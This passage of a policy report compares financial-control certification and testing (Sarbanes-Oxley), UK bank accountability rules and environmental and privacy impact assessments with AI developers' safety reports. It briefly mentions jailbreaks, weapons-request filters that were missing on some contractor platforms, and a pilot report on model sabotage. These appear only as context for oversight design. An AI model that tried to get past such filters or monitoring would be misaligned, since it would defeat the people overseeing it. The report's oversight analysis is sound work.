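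The studies disagree about investors, and none of them measured what happened inside the companies. A frightened chief executive might spend July checking the accounts, find them correct and sign, and investors who already trusted the figures would learn nothing new. A signature could also reassure investors even if nobody had checked anything. Haslem told Yeager that certification "imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit", but a flat share price is far from enough to establish that. The test also covered only a single order with a single deadline, so it can't show the effect of asking the same executives to sign every quarter for years.

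Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires annual testing of financial controls, and an auditor who finds a serious flaw issues an adverse opinion. Li, Sun and Ettredge (2010), in *Financial executive qualifications, financial executive turnover, and adverse SOX 404 opinions*, studied companies that received an adverse opinion for 2004, the first year of the requirement. Their finance chiefs were less qualified than those at other companies, and more of them left in 2005. Hiring a new finance chief was associated with a better opinion afterwards only when the replacement was better qualified.

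That association may not be causal, since a company serious about repairs may both recruit better people and spend more on fixing its controls. But it fits common sense, because naming someone gives the company a person to dismiss, and dismissal helps only if the replacement can do the work.

Companies may also choose whom to dismiss partly for show. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had to correct their published earnings, comparing those narrowly bound by the Act with similar ones narrowly exempt from it. The two groups replaced their chief executives at different rates, but not their finance chiefs. A finance chief is more directly connected to wrong accounts, while a chief executive's departure is more visible. If companies had chosen whom to dismiss based on what caused the error, the rates should have differed for finance chiefs too.

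### Writing down who does what in a bank

British regulators went further than requiring signatures. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016 after the financial crisis, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map showing how these statements fit together and that someone is responsible for every area. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

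The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (2020), in *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, found that about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. That figure deserves some scepticism because the firms were answering their own supervisor and had no strong reason to call its rules useless. The evaluation also had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime, and it can't separate the effect of writing responsibilities down from the effects of threatened penalties or checks on who may hold a senior job.

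The map is nevertheless a useful idea for AI companies, because it starts from the organisation instead of the report. A sub-certifier signs for a paragraph already in the report, so a system missing from the report has no signatory. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report left out the platforms where contractors worked without weapons filters. If Anthropic had asked every contributor to sign, it could have collected honest signatures from all of them and still missed those platforms. A complete map would at least have required somebody to write a name beside them.

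### An author who knows what the company wants

Expecting to have to explain a judgement can also affect how carefully a named person thinks. Psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most likely to question their reasoning when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose view they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached their judgement than about whether the outcome was good.

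These conditions matter because people who know what the audience thinks can most easily prepare for its questions by agreeing with it, and people who have already committed to a decision put their effort into defending it. Even when the conditions are met, extra effort can backfire, since people anxious to seem thorough may give weight to irrelevant details.

An employee writing a safety report for a new model usually knows what its readers want. The executives want to release the model, customers may be waiting for it, and the employee's bonus or shares may depend on the result. When the evidence is ambiguous, the employee can see without being told that rating the risk "very low" will cause less trouble than rating it "low", and can find respectable reasons for doing so.

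Under the old version of Anthropic's policy, a finding of dangerous capability could have forced the company to stop. Karnofsky said he felt enormous pressure then to conclude that models lacked such capabilities or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Even without the automatic pause, an author knows which finding the company would prefer.

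The internal criticism of Anthropic's Risk Reports meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, since it comes from knowledgeable colleagues and concerns methods and evidence. But a Risk Report mostly covers models the company has already released, so writing one partly means explaining decisions already made. The 2025 pilot report on sabotage was written under better conditions, because Anthropic's policy attached no consequence to its conclusion. That may be one reason the report dropped its original three-part argument.

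In most of the underlying experiments, people, often students, made short, artificial judgements, so applying the results to a team writing for six months requires some extrapolation. The results do suggest some easy precautions. A company could appoint the author before testing begins and before anyone sets a release date, and could have people outside the product team judge the work by the quality of its argument.

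### Who answers for an AI safety report

Among the leading developers, Anthropic ties its report most clearly to individuals. The post of Responsible Scaling Officer has existed since the first version of the policy, as Williams and Freund note, and the chief executive and the officer make the final decision on each Risk Report. Under the current version, the officer is also responsible for approving model releases based on the company's risk assessments, making sure the policy has enough resources, reviewing major contracts for consistency with it, and receiving reports of breaches. These powers give the officer much more influence over the facts in the report than editing it alone would.

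The same officer also interprets the policy and helps propose changes to it. If a rule is ambiguous, the officer can read it generously, approve a release on that reading, and later suggest rewording the rule to match. Anthropic has some protections against this. The board must approve changes to the policy, and staff can report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer. At least one board member must receive any report about the officer's own conduct. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but it does not judge whether the decisions were good.

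OpenAI relies more on a committee. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee on safety and security oversees the process. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve response plans. A committee can bring together more expertise than one officer and is harder for one executive to pressure, but its members can more easily assume that someone else has read the full report.

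The EU Code of Practice is the most specific about roles. Companies that follow it assign oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or similar body, and make suitable executives, such as the heads of research or products, responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who must not also run research or product development, has to support and monitor them. Another person, such as the head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the arrangements work. Separating the monitoring executive from product work is valuable because the report's author then has at least one senior reader who isn't also trying to ship the model. Privacy law similarly requires companies to appoint privacy officers.

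California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the internal governance that will ensure it follows its own framework, but lets the developer decide who does what. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the company faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires an executive to certify a safety report personally, as section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for financial reports. Anthropic's voluntary approval procedure creates a clear record of who decided, but it isn't backed by criminal penalties like those in section 906 for false certification.

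### One officer and a shared target

Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) shows that a named officer can make a difference without the threat of a criminal penalty. According to Karnofsky, the company's researchers prioritized the filters for weapons requests largely because the Responsible Scaling Policy had created pressure to do so. He thought that without a shared goal, only some of the teams involved would have cared about jailbreaks, and the protection would have been weak because it depended on a series of tasks all going right.

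The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that could weaken the filters, wherever in the company they were made. Karnofsky, who reported to the officer, advised teams on what they had to do to meet the standard. Anyone whose decision endangered the public target could expect others to object.

Karnofsky credits this to the policy, not to the later safeguards report, and is unsure whether protection against this misuse deserved so much of the company's effort. His account is good evidence that a clear target can get a large organisation to act when someone is responsible for meeting it, but only indirect evidence about the effects of writing reports.

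The same policy was less effective on computer security, where staff disagreed about the target. Some thought the standard required Anthropic to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Others thought it excluded such insiders. An officer can't hold a security team to a standard that its members interpret differently. An early draft of a report might have helped, because its author would have had to specify which thieves the company claimed it could stop.

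### Should AI executives sign personally?

The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes applying almost all of the financial-reporting model to AI companies, including personal certification by executives, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI companies now report on their own safety without outside verification or personal liability for misrepresentation, much as companies did before the accounting scandals. It also proposes preventing executives from treating an AI system as a legal person in order to shift blame onto it.

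The best argument for personal certification is that it gives people a reason to make sure safety information reaches the person who signs. A chief executive who had to certify that the company had a working channel for reporting safety problems would want to know whether the channel worked, and might give the person running it more staff. If a colleague wanted to leave out an awkward result, the head of safeguards could reply that the chief executive might have to answer for the omission.

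Accountants can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but no comparable rules exist for deciding that a catastrophic risk is "low". If an executive faced prison for getting that word wrong, lawyers would take over the drafting. They would replace "we believe the filters stop nearly all such requests" with "we are not aware of material deficiencies in the filters", which is safer to sign, but colleagues would learn much less from it. Any effect that writing the report has on the company also depends on authors writing down their doubts, and they might stop doing so because a candid note in a draft could later be used to prove that the signer knew of those doubts.

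Naming a responsible officer also risks scapegoating. A company facing criticism after an accident could dismiss its safety officer and keep the release schedule the officer had advised against. The research on finance chiefs suggests that a replacement with no better skills would do little to fix the underlying problem. Good candidates might also refuse a job that made them personally liable but gave them no power to delay a model.

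A narrower certificate would avoid much of this. The executive could sign only for facts that can be checked, such as which systems the report covers, who tested the safeguards on each, and whether the board received the reviewers' objections in full. The certificate would leave out the judgement about risk, so the people making that judgement could be wrong in good faith. This is also closer to the conditions in which Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helps, because people would be judged on how they reached a conclusion.

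In February 2026, an Anthropic executive could truthfully have signed a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, the weapons filters were working. Without first having someone check, the executive would have found it much harder to sign a statement that staff had listed every place where people could use the models and confirmed that the filters were working in each one.

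## Testing controls and repairing them: Sarbanes-Oxley section 404

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a yearly check of whether a company's financial controls work, whereas an executive can certify the company's accounts just by reading colleagues' reports. It is probably the closest precedent for a rule that would make AI developers test their own safeguards and publish the results, and accounting researchers have studied its effects for two decades.

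### What managers and auditors have to do

The section has two parts, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Under 404(a), the managers of every listed company must assess its controls over financial reporting as of the last day of the financial year and publish their conclusion in the annual report. Under 404(b), an outside auditor must examine the same controls and give an opinion on them. Many smaller companies are exempt from 404(b). In June 2025, the exemption covered companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million, or less than $700 million if their revenues were under $100 million. It also covered most newly listed companies for up to five years.

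Managers start with the accounts and decide which figures could be badly wrong and how, then look for the control that should stop each error. Employees write down who carries out the control, when, and what record it leaves. Someone then tests it, typically by choosing a sample of transactions and asking for the records. The tester has to consider both whether the control is well designed and whether employees follow it.

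The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, sorts the resulting flaws by severity in Auditing Standard 2201. A **deficiency** is any flaw that could let an error through. A **significant deficiency** is one that deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting. A **material weakness** leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant misstatement will go uncaught. Managers must disclose any material weakness that exists at year-end, and even one prevents them from calling their controls effective. Severity depends on the error a flaw could allow, so a company can have a material weakness even though its published figures are correct.

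A company that finds such a flaw in March has nine months to repair it, test the new control and report effective controls in December. If writing the report changes the company, the change should appear in these early repairs, but they leave few public records, so researchers mostly study the flaws that companies did not fix in time.

Section 404 does not require a company to fix anything. In *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025), the Harvard law professor John Coates told a House subcommittee in June that even a large company may keep a weak control if it tells investors. In the hearing's transcript, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2025), Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, saw some truth in this "at a high level of theory". In practice, Cunningham said, an auditor has to ask for certain things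 and get certain answers, which puts companies under enormous pressure. Coates answered that companies do use this freedom, since 10 to 20 percent of listed companies report material weaknesses, some of them year after year. Coates is right about the law, but few managers will defy the auditor whose signature they need, so Cunningham's description is probably closer to what a finance department experiences during a year-end audit.

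### An inventory count that nobody reconciles

Suppose a company distributes bicycle parts from one large warehouse. Its computer system records every delivery and sale, and the company uses those records to value the stock in its accounts. Four times a year, warehouse staff count what is on the shelves and save the results in a shared folder. The finance staff believe somebody compares the count with the system's records, and the warehouse staff believe finance does it.

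In April an employee documenting the company's controls writes, "We count inventory quarterly and correct the records for any differences." A tester asks for the last four comparisons of the counts with the records. The warehouse staff have four counts but no comparisons, because nobody has made one since a colleague left two years ago.

The tester then compares the March count with the system. The system shows stock worth $46 million, but the shelves hold only $43 million. Some returned goods went into the system twice, staff threw away damaged parts without recording them, and a small amount of stock seems to have been stolen.

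Managers have decided that an error of $2 million would matter to investors, so the $3 million gap is already too large. They also check whether another control would have caught it. The finance chief reviews profit margins every month but would probably not have questioned a difference under $5 million. No other control would have caught the gap, so they class the deficiency as a material weakness.

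The company gives the comparison to a named accountant, who has to finish it within five working days of each count. The accountant investigates any difference above $10,000, and a second person approves changes to the records. Managers also correct the $3 million error and work out whether it affected accounts the company has already published. The tester returns after the June and September counts and finds that the accountant did both comparisons properly, so managers can report at year-end that the control works. If the tester had first asked in late November, the company would have had no time to show that the repair worked, and investors would have read about the weakness.

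The count matters so much here because it can catch errors from many causes. Guidance from the North Carolina State Treasurer uses a similar case to distinguish security devices, which prevent theft, from regular counts, which detect missing goods afterwards. A company with poor locks and careful counts may lose stock and still report its inventory correctly. The company in this example had counts, but they detected nothing because nobody used the results. KPMG found ineffective counting programmes among the inventory weaknesses that companies reported in 2025.

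Repairing the control also helps people who never read the accounts. The purchasing manager relied on the same system and had not reordered some popular brake parts because it showed 400 in stock when there were none.

### What improved after companies repaired their controls

In *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* (2006, published in a journal in 2008), Skaife, Collins and colleagues studied accruals, the entries a company makes for income or costs before cash changes hands. Many accruals are estimates, such as how many customers won't pay, and they become less reliable when records are poor. Companies that reported control flaws had less reliable accruals than companies that did not, with unusually large errors in both directions. This suggests honest mistakes more than fraud, since a company that cheats usually wants its profits to look higher.

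Accruals became more reliable at companies whose auditors confirmed that they had repaired their controls, compared with companies that left their flaws in place. An auditor's confirmation is stronger evidence of a repair than the company's own word. However, the companies chose whether to make repairs, and one that replaced a weak finance team might have produced better accounts that year even without repairing its controls.

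The benefits seem to reach beyond the accounts. In *Does Ineffective Internal Control over Financial Reporting affect a Firm's Operations?*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2015) examined companies that had reported material weaknesses in tracking inventory. These companies sold and replaced their stock more slowly than companies with effective controls, and more often had to write down its value. After they repaired the tracking, their stock moved faster, and their sales, gross profit and operating cash flow rose. Simple Studies' *Impact of material weaknesses in internal controls on operational performance*, a summary for practitioners, gives the average turnover as 8.37 times a year with such a weakness and 14.03 without, a difference of about 17 days of stock. Comparing averages can exaggerate the effect of controls, because some businesses, such as furniture makers, hold goods longer than others,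 such as grocers.

The inventory result is the best evidence that repairing a control for reporting purposes also helps a company run its business. The people who decide when to reorder brake parts use the same records as the accountants. Investors may press a company to publish better figures, but they don't make those decisions. However, companies with weak controls are a small and unusual group. *When Does Internal Control over Financial Reporting Curb Resource Extraction?*, a later study of controls in China, reports that only 7.2 percent of the annual observations in Feng and colleagues' sample involved ineffective controls.

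Kim and Goh found in *Internal Control and Operational Efficiency* that companies with material weaknesses were already less efficient than other companies in the years before they disclosed them. The gap disappeared after the companies fixed the weaknesses. Bad publicity therefore can't have caused the inefficiency, though it could have prompted the repair. A general turnaround at a struggling company would produce much the same pattern.

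The research on investment is harder to interpret. Cheng, Dhaliwal and Zhang (2013), in *Does investment efficiency improve after the disclosure of material weaknesses*, found that before companies disclosed weaknesses, those short of money invested too little and those with plenty invested too much. Both problems shrank significantly after disclosure. Better internal figures might have helped managers choose projects, or lenders and shareholders who read the disclosures may have started watching spending more closely. Lai, Liu and Chen, in *Internal control quality and investment efficiency*, give some support to the first explanation. After leaving out companies that had corrected their accounts, and adjusting for the quality of reported earnings, they still found poorer investment at companies with weak controls. But they compared different companies, so bad management might have caused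 both the weak controls and the poor investment.

Investors do seem to press for repairs. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk*, by the team that studied accruals (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues), found that auditor-confirmed changes in a company's controls moved its cost of equity by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The cost of equity is the yearly return that shareholders require, so for a company with a billion dollars of equity, the difference is $5 million to $15 million a year. Coates also told Congress that companies at first spent more on controls because they feared how the market would respond to a disclosed weakness. Much of the early repair work was therefore probably a publication effect, even when it happened months before the report came out.

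A study of a different accounting rule isolates learning better. Until 2001, American companies that bought another business wrote off the premium they had paid, called goodwill, in regular instalments. A new rule, SFAS 142, then made them estimate each year whether the business was still worth the amount recorded on their books, so managers had to gather information about its prospects. *Financial reporting changes and the internal information environment* (Cheng, Cho and Yang, 2018) found that managers' earnings forecasts at affected companies became more accurate relative to those at other companies. The rule applied to every company with goodwill, whether or not its managers wanted to learn anything, so self-selection is much less of a problem than in studies of repairs.

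SFAS 142 is only indirectly relevant to section 404, since it required a new estimate and did not involve testing controls. Managers also publish their forecasts, so they still face some pressure from investors. But that pressure probably wouldn't make a forecast more accurate unless managers also knew more.

### Repairs that do not last

Many companies are slow to fix the weaknesses they find. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham's written testimony (2025), cites an early study of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006. Only 59 percent corrected them within a year, and 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness three years later. The pattern has persisted. KPMG counted 740 companies that reported weaknesses between 2021 and 2025, and 269 of them did so in more than one year, though some may have repaired one weakness and then found another.

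Money explains part of this. In *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, Ge and McVay (2005) read 261 companies' descriptions of their weaknesses and found that the underlying problem was usually that the company had not committed enough resources to accounting. *The impact of Sarbanes-Oxley on internal control remediation*, which followed companies from their 2004 reports to their 2005 ones, found that larger and more profitable companies were more likely to complete a repair. This complicates the studies of improvement after repair, because the companies that fixed their controls already had an advantage over those that didn't. It also means that a company can describe a flaw accurately and still lack the staff to fix it.

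Some announced repairs may also be superficial. Andrew Imdieke, who ran internal audit at the Borders bookshop chain before becoming an accounting professor, grew sceptical of them after seeing companies report an inventory weakness and then say they had fixed it. "There isn't really a guidebook for how to fix a control," he said in Mendoza College of Business' *Time is on management's side, study shows*. He also noticed that managers sometimes did the minimum because they saw no immediate benefit from a repair.

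### Companies find less than their auditors do

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham used audit firms' records from the early years of section 404 in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011). They found that auditors detected about three-quarters of the flaws that remained unrepaired, mostly by testing controls. Companies also tended to rate flaws as less serious than their auditors did.

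These numbers are discouraging for anyone who expects a company to discover its own problems by writing a report. They may somewhat understate what companies found, because a flaw that employees found in April and repaired by September would not be on a list of unrepaired flaws. But managers still missed a great deal, even though they had a legal duty to look and knew that an auditor was coming.

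Requiring managers to publish an assessment of their company's controls seems to make a difference even without a separate audit of those controls. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, used the staggered introduction of the rules between 2003 and 2008 to compare small companies. Reports of material weaknesses rose substantially when auditors first tested a company's controls, and by a similar amount when managers first had to publish their own assessment and the auditor did only an ordinary audit of the accounts. But an independent accountant still checked these companies' figures every year, and AI developers have no equivalent of that audit.

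Auditors miss many weaknesses too. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that later corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weakness while the accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. In a 2023 study described by GAO, 34 percent of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable had received an adverse opinion on controls beforehand. The other 66 percent had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. Cunningham cites even lower figures for 2013 to 2022, when only 8 to 26 percent of control reports issued before a major correction identified the issue that caused it.

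All of these percentages are based on companies where something went wrong, so they don't measure how many errors the controls prevented. They do show that a favourable report is weak evidence that a company has no serious flaw.

Some of the omissions occur because the assessment covers only formal financial controls. In *Is Operational Control Risk Informative of Undetected Financial Reporting Deficiencies?*, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Vyas (2016) studied data breaches, which reveal operational problems outside those controls. They concluded that such problems can point to undetected flaws in financial reporting, and questioned how complete the official assessments were. A tester who follows the approved list of financial controls has little reason to ask the computer security team about a recent break-in.

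Companies may also have good reason not to report weak controls. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu studied companies that had to correct their accounts. Shareholder lawsuits and departures of managers and auditors were more common at companies that had previously reported weak controls than at those that had not. Their explanation is that managers who have admitted a weakness can't easily claim they didn't know about it. The companies that reported weak controls may also have had worse problems to begin with, so some of the difference may be deserved.

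### The cost, and who should pay it

By Cunningham's figures, larger companies spent an average of $7.3 million putting the Act into practice in the first years, and smaller ones spent $1.5 million. Costs then fell as companies learned the routine, and in 2007 the PCAOB cut the testing it required from auditors. Internal spending has more recently averaged about $1.6 million a year, with 11,800 hours of work.

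Audit bills don't usually show the cost of testing controls separately, so GAO used the change in total audit fees as a rough guide at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it, after a smaller rise the year before. The sample was too small to represent all listed companies. One audit committee member told GAO that the auditor's hours on controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed changing demands from the PCAOB. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007.

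In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies just above the $75 million line, which had to comply, with companies just below it, which could wait. He found that compliance made reported earnings more cautious but on balance reduced the market value of small companies. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so this is better evidence of cause than most studies of section 404. But the study covers the years when compliance was most expensive, and a share price reflects only the costs and benefits to the company's own investors.

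Exempting small companies also has costs. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (2017), by Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them lost an estimated $719 million in earnings, nearly twice the savings, because they failed to repair weaknesses that an audit would probably have exposed. Share prices were also slow to reflect an estimated $935 million of bad news. These totals are rough because the researchers had to predict which companies were hiding weaknesses or unaware of them.

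At the June 2025 hearing, members of Congress were more interested in what companies give up to pay for compliance. Allen (2025), in *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors*, described research on young companies that spend heavily on new products and don't yet make a profit. According to figures the subcommittee's chair quoted, these companies cut research and development relative to their size by 9 to 12 percent after 404(b) took effect, and filed about 6 percent fewer patents. Their patents also became safer and narrower, and led to fewer later inventions. Allen and her coauthors found no offsetting improvement in these companies' financial reporting, although they did find one at mature companies.

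The researchers think that money is only part of the explanation. Controls tend to centralise decisions and add formal approvals, which suits a company that is refining an existing product but can slow down research that depends on trying unusual ideas and abandoning them quickly. The patents changed in character even after the researchers allowed for lower spending, which fits this account.

Frank Watanabe, the chief executive of the skin-drug company Arcutis, told the subcommittee that the money his company spent complying with 404(b) came out of research. Arcutis became subject to 404(b) in 2021, before it had sold anything, because its shares had become valuable. Its audit fees roughly doubled, and it has since spent around $11 million on compliance. The complaint is reasonable, but that sum is less than one percent of the approximately $1.4 billion Arcutis had invested in its products.

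Coates praised Allen's study and pointed out that, according to its results, most companies subject to 404(b) benefit. He thought the problems of young companies were real but that regulators could adjust the audit for them without a new law. Allen's findings come from the introduction of section 404 in the early 2000s, and she warned Congress that the general ideas were more likely to hold today than the exact estimates.

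Companies subject to the outside audit are less hostile to it than the hearing might suggest. Coates cites a 2013 GAO survey in which 80 percent of companies said the audit improved the quality of their controls, and 53 percent said it improved their financial reporting. Allen notes that a 2014 review of more than 120 studies, which Coates co-wrote, found the evidence too mixed to decide whether the law as a whole has been worth the money.

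Cunningham also points out that Congress made several changes at once. The same Act strengthened audit committees and made executives certify the accounts, and either change could explain better reporting. Corrections to published accounts fell from 1,788 in 2006 to 479 in 2024, much more steeply than the number of listed companies. Coates attributes the fall to better controls, but nobody can say how much of it section 404 caused.

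### Using the same method on AI safeguards

An AI developer could use the same basic test now. If a draft safety report says that staff review every alert from a filter, a tester would ask for last month's alerts and the record of what staff did about each one. The developer could also grade flaws as accountants do, by the harm they might allow rather than the harm they have caused so far. It could set the assessment date late enough to leave time for repairs before it.

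Grading flaws would be harder for an AI developer because there is no agreed measure of acceptable risk. The bicycle company's managers could compare a $3 million error with a $2 million limit. If a safeguards team learned that its filter missed one dangerous request in 500, one sensible person could call the flaw trivial and another could call it disqualifying. AI developers also have no standard list of the controls they should have.

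The research on who finds flaws is a strong reason to let outsiders run their own tests rather than only read the company's draft. But the people who audit large AI developers under the Illinois law will have to learn much of the job as they go. Financial auditing, by contrast, is an established profession with its own regulator, the PCAOB. According to Coates, the PCAOB inspected more than 230 audit firms in one year and reviewed over 900 of their audits.

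When a company corrects its accounts, researchers can also check whether its earlier report on controls mentioned the problem, as Rice and Weber did. Anthropic's correction of its weapons rating was similar, but it is only one case. If a safeguard doesn't work but nobody attacks it, the safety report that called it effective may never be corrected.

Before accountants test a sample of transactions, they check that the list they are sampling from adds up to the total in the accounts, because otherwise the list could leave out a whole warehouse's transactions. An AI developer could likewise compare the number of answers its models produced in a month with the number its filters checked. This would have helped Anthropic find its missing filters, because the contractors' conversations would have shown up as the difference between the two numbers.

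## Assessing a project before it is approved: environmental and privacy impact assessments

Companies test controls to learn whether their existing safeguards work. An impact assessment is done before a project is approved, so if its planners don't like the findings, they can still move, redesign or drop the project, usually for much less than a later repair would cost.

Most rules that require a project to be assessed before it is approved derive from an American environmental law that is more than fifty years old, so researchers have had decades to study whether it changed the agencies that had to follow it. Privacy assessments came later and use much of the same design.

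### What an environmental impact statement requires

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969, largely because the government was causing some of the country's environmental damage. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, describe agencies that built dams, highways and energy facilities with no duty to account for the harm these projects did.

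An agency usually begins with a short study, called an environmental assessment, of whether a project's effects are likely to be significant. If they are, it must write a full **environmental impact statement**. To prepare it, the agency asks specialists, other agencies and local people which effects to examine, predicts those effects, compares alternatives and publishes a draft for comment. Citizens can sue an agency that skips any of these steps. NEPA requires the agency to take a "hard look" at the harm but does not dictate its decision, so the agency may choose an option that isn't the least damaging (Ruple, Tanana and Williams, 2020, *Does NEPA Help or Harm ESA Critical Habitat Designations?*).

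Full environmental impact statements are uncommon. The lawyer Dinah Bear told a House committee that there were 397 draft and final statements in 2012 across about 85 agencies. Most federal actions fall into categories that need no written environmental analysis.

### Hiring people who care about fish

Serge Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service for his book *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), and argued that NEPA changed them through the specialists they had to hire. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) relates his argument in response to the concern that an agency indifferent to rivers might treat information about them as useless paperwork and not change its plans.

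Suppose civil engineers run an agency that builds dams. The environmental impact statement for a new dam has to predict what will happen to the fish, and the engineers don't know, so the agency hires fisheries scientists, who probably value fish more than the engineers do. The scientists still work there after they finish the statement, and they can object to the next dam while it is only a sketch.

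Hiring specialists doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to them. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) reports that Taylor also found an environmental unit's effectiveness depended on its commitment, its autonomy, outside support and clear goals.

*Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service* (Ackerman, 1990) describes major changes at the agency, drawing on Ackerman's ten years of working there. Until about 1970, most of the agency's professional employees were foresters. Twenty years later, it also employed wildlife biologists, landscape architects, sociologists, geologists and archaeologists. It had also generally replaced its separate, largely uncoordinated plans for timber, wildlife and other resources with one plan for each forest.

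NEPA was only one cause of this. Public attitudes to the forests had been shifting since the 1950s, and a separate 1976 law required a planning process that overlapped with NEPA so heavily that Ackerman found it hard to tell their effects apart. The new staff didn't always win. Despite internal dissent, the Forest Service often sold timber in areas without roads before doing the analysis that courts required. It picked sales it thought nobody would notice, and withdrew them if somebody appealed.

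Fear of appeals seems to have mattered across the government. Many agencies resisted NEPA at first, and Bamberger and Mulligan report that agency employees credited the later change to strong oversight, which the law's text had not provided for. Courts halted projects whose statements were inadequate, and the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, issued increasingly detailed instructions. After 25 years, CEQ declared that the law had succeeded in making agencies take that hard look, though CEQ was hardly a neutral judge, since it oversaw the programme.

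The specialists gained influence through the writing of the statements, because agencies needed them to compile the documents. But agencies might have hired fewer specialists, or ignored them more often, if outsiders had been unable to sue.

### Softening a project to avoid the statement

An agency can also avoid the full statement by making its project less harmful. *Toward a smarter NEPA* (Karkkainen, 2002) describes this as an accidental benefit of the law. The statement is so slow and expensive that it works as a "penalty default", an unpleasant requirement that people change their behaviour to avoid.

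For example, an agency planning a road that would drain a marsh could raise part of the road on piers and restore another marsh nearby, so that the predicted damage no longer counts as significant. The agency could then publish a short assessment with a "finding of no significant impact" instead of a full environmental impact statement. The requirement to write a full statement would have reduced the damage even though the agency never wrote one. A researcher who only compared projects before and after full statements would miss this change.

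This arrangement is weak because the agency only has to predict that the damage will be small. NEPA does not require anyone to measure the damage afterward, so Karkkainen argues that the real effects remain unknown. In 2011, the government advised agencies to set measurable standards for their promises to keep damage small and to monitor whether they kept them, which suggests that many had not been doing so. Legal Planet points out that an agency might also put off useful work, such as managing a forest to reduce fire risk, because the work could require a full statement.

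An AI developer could respond to a reporting threshold in the same way, by withholding a model's riskiest tools so that a short report would be enough. The model would be safer for as long as the tools stayed off.

Karkkainen argues that agencies that do write full statements often produce enormous documents that tell the reader little, because they could be sued for leaving information out.

### How much the statements change

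Ortolano and Shepherd reviewed case studies and concluded that impact assessments had much less influence than their first supporters had hoped. The most common useful result of an assessment was a list of measures to reduce harm. A sponsor might scale a project down, drop a damaging part of it, repair the land afterwards or buy similar land elsewhere. Sponsors were much less likely to change the project's location or choose a different kind of project, because they had usually made those decisions before the assessment began, and in some cases construction had already started. Few governments required sponsors to carry out the measures, and few researchers had checked whether they did.

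There were exceptions. A Dutch evaluation found that assessments had led sponsors to withdraw unsound projects and choose better sites for others. In Taiwan, opponents of a dam on the Liwu River ridiculed the consultants assessing it for giving a numerical score to the loss of a treasured landscape. After a second, independent assessment and a review of the dam's economics, the government stopped the project and made the area a national park. The second assessment probably contributed to that outcome, as did public anger at the first.

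Most studies of environmental assessment have no comparison group. Ruple and colleagues had one because federal appeals courts disagreed over whether NEPA applies when the government designates habitat for endangered species. They compared 643 habitat designation rules, some of which went through NEPA analysis while others, written under otherwise identical procedures, did not.

Although NEPA analysis is often criticized for causing delay, rules with it took over three months less on average than rules without it. The size of the protected area also changed less between the proposed rule and the final one. This could mean that the analysis had little effect on the decision, or that officials thought harder before they published a proposal and so had less to correct afterwards. Ruple and colleagues considered the second explanation but could not test it because their data began with the proposal.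 Nearly all the analyses were short assessments, so the findings may not hold for full statements.

The same problem affects any study of published AI safety reports. If drafting a report led the company to change a model before its release, the published report would describe only the improved version.

### What a privacy assessment requires

A **privacy impact assessment** applies the same idea to personal information. New Zealand and Canada pioneered it in the 1990s, and the US E-Government Act of 2002 made it compulsory for federal agencies. An agency must complete one before it develops or buys a computer system that holds information about identifiable people. Its chief information officer or equivalent must review the assessment, and the agency must publish it if practicable.

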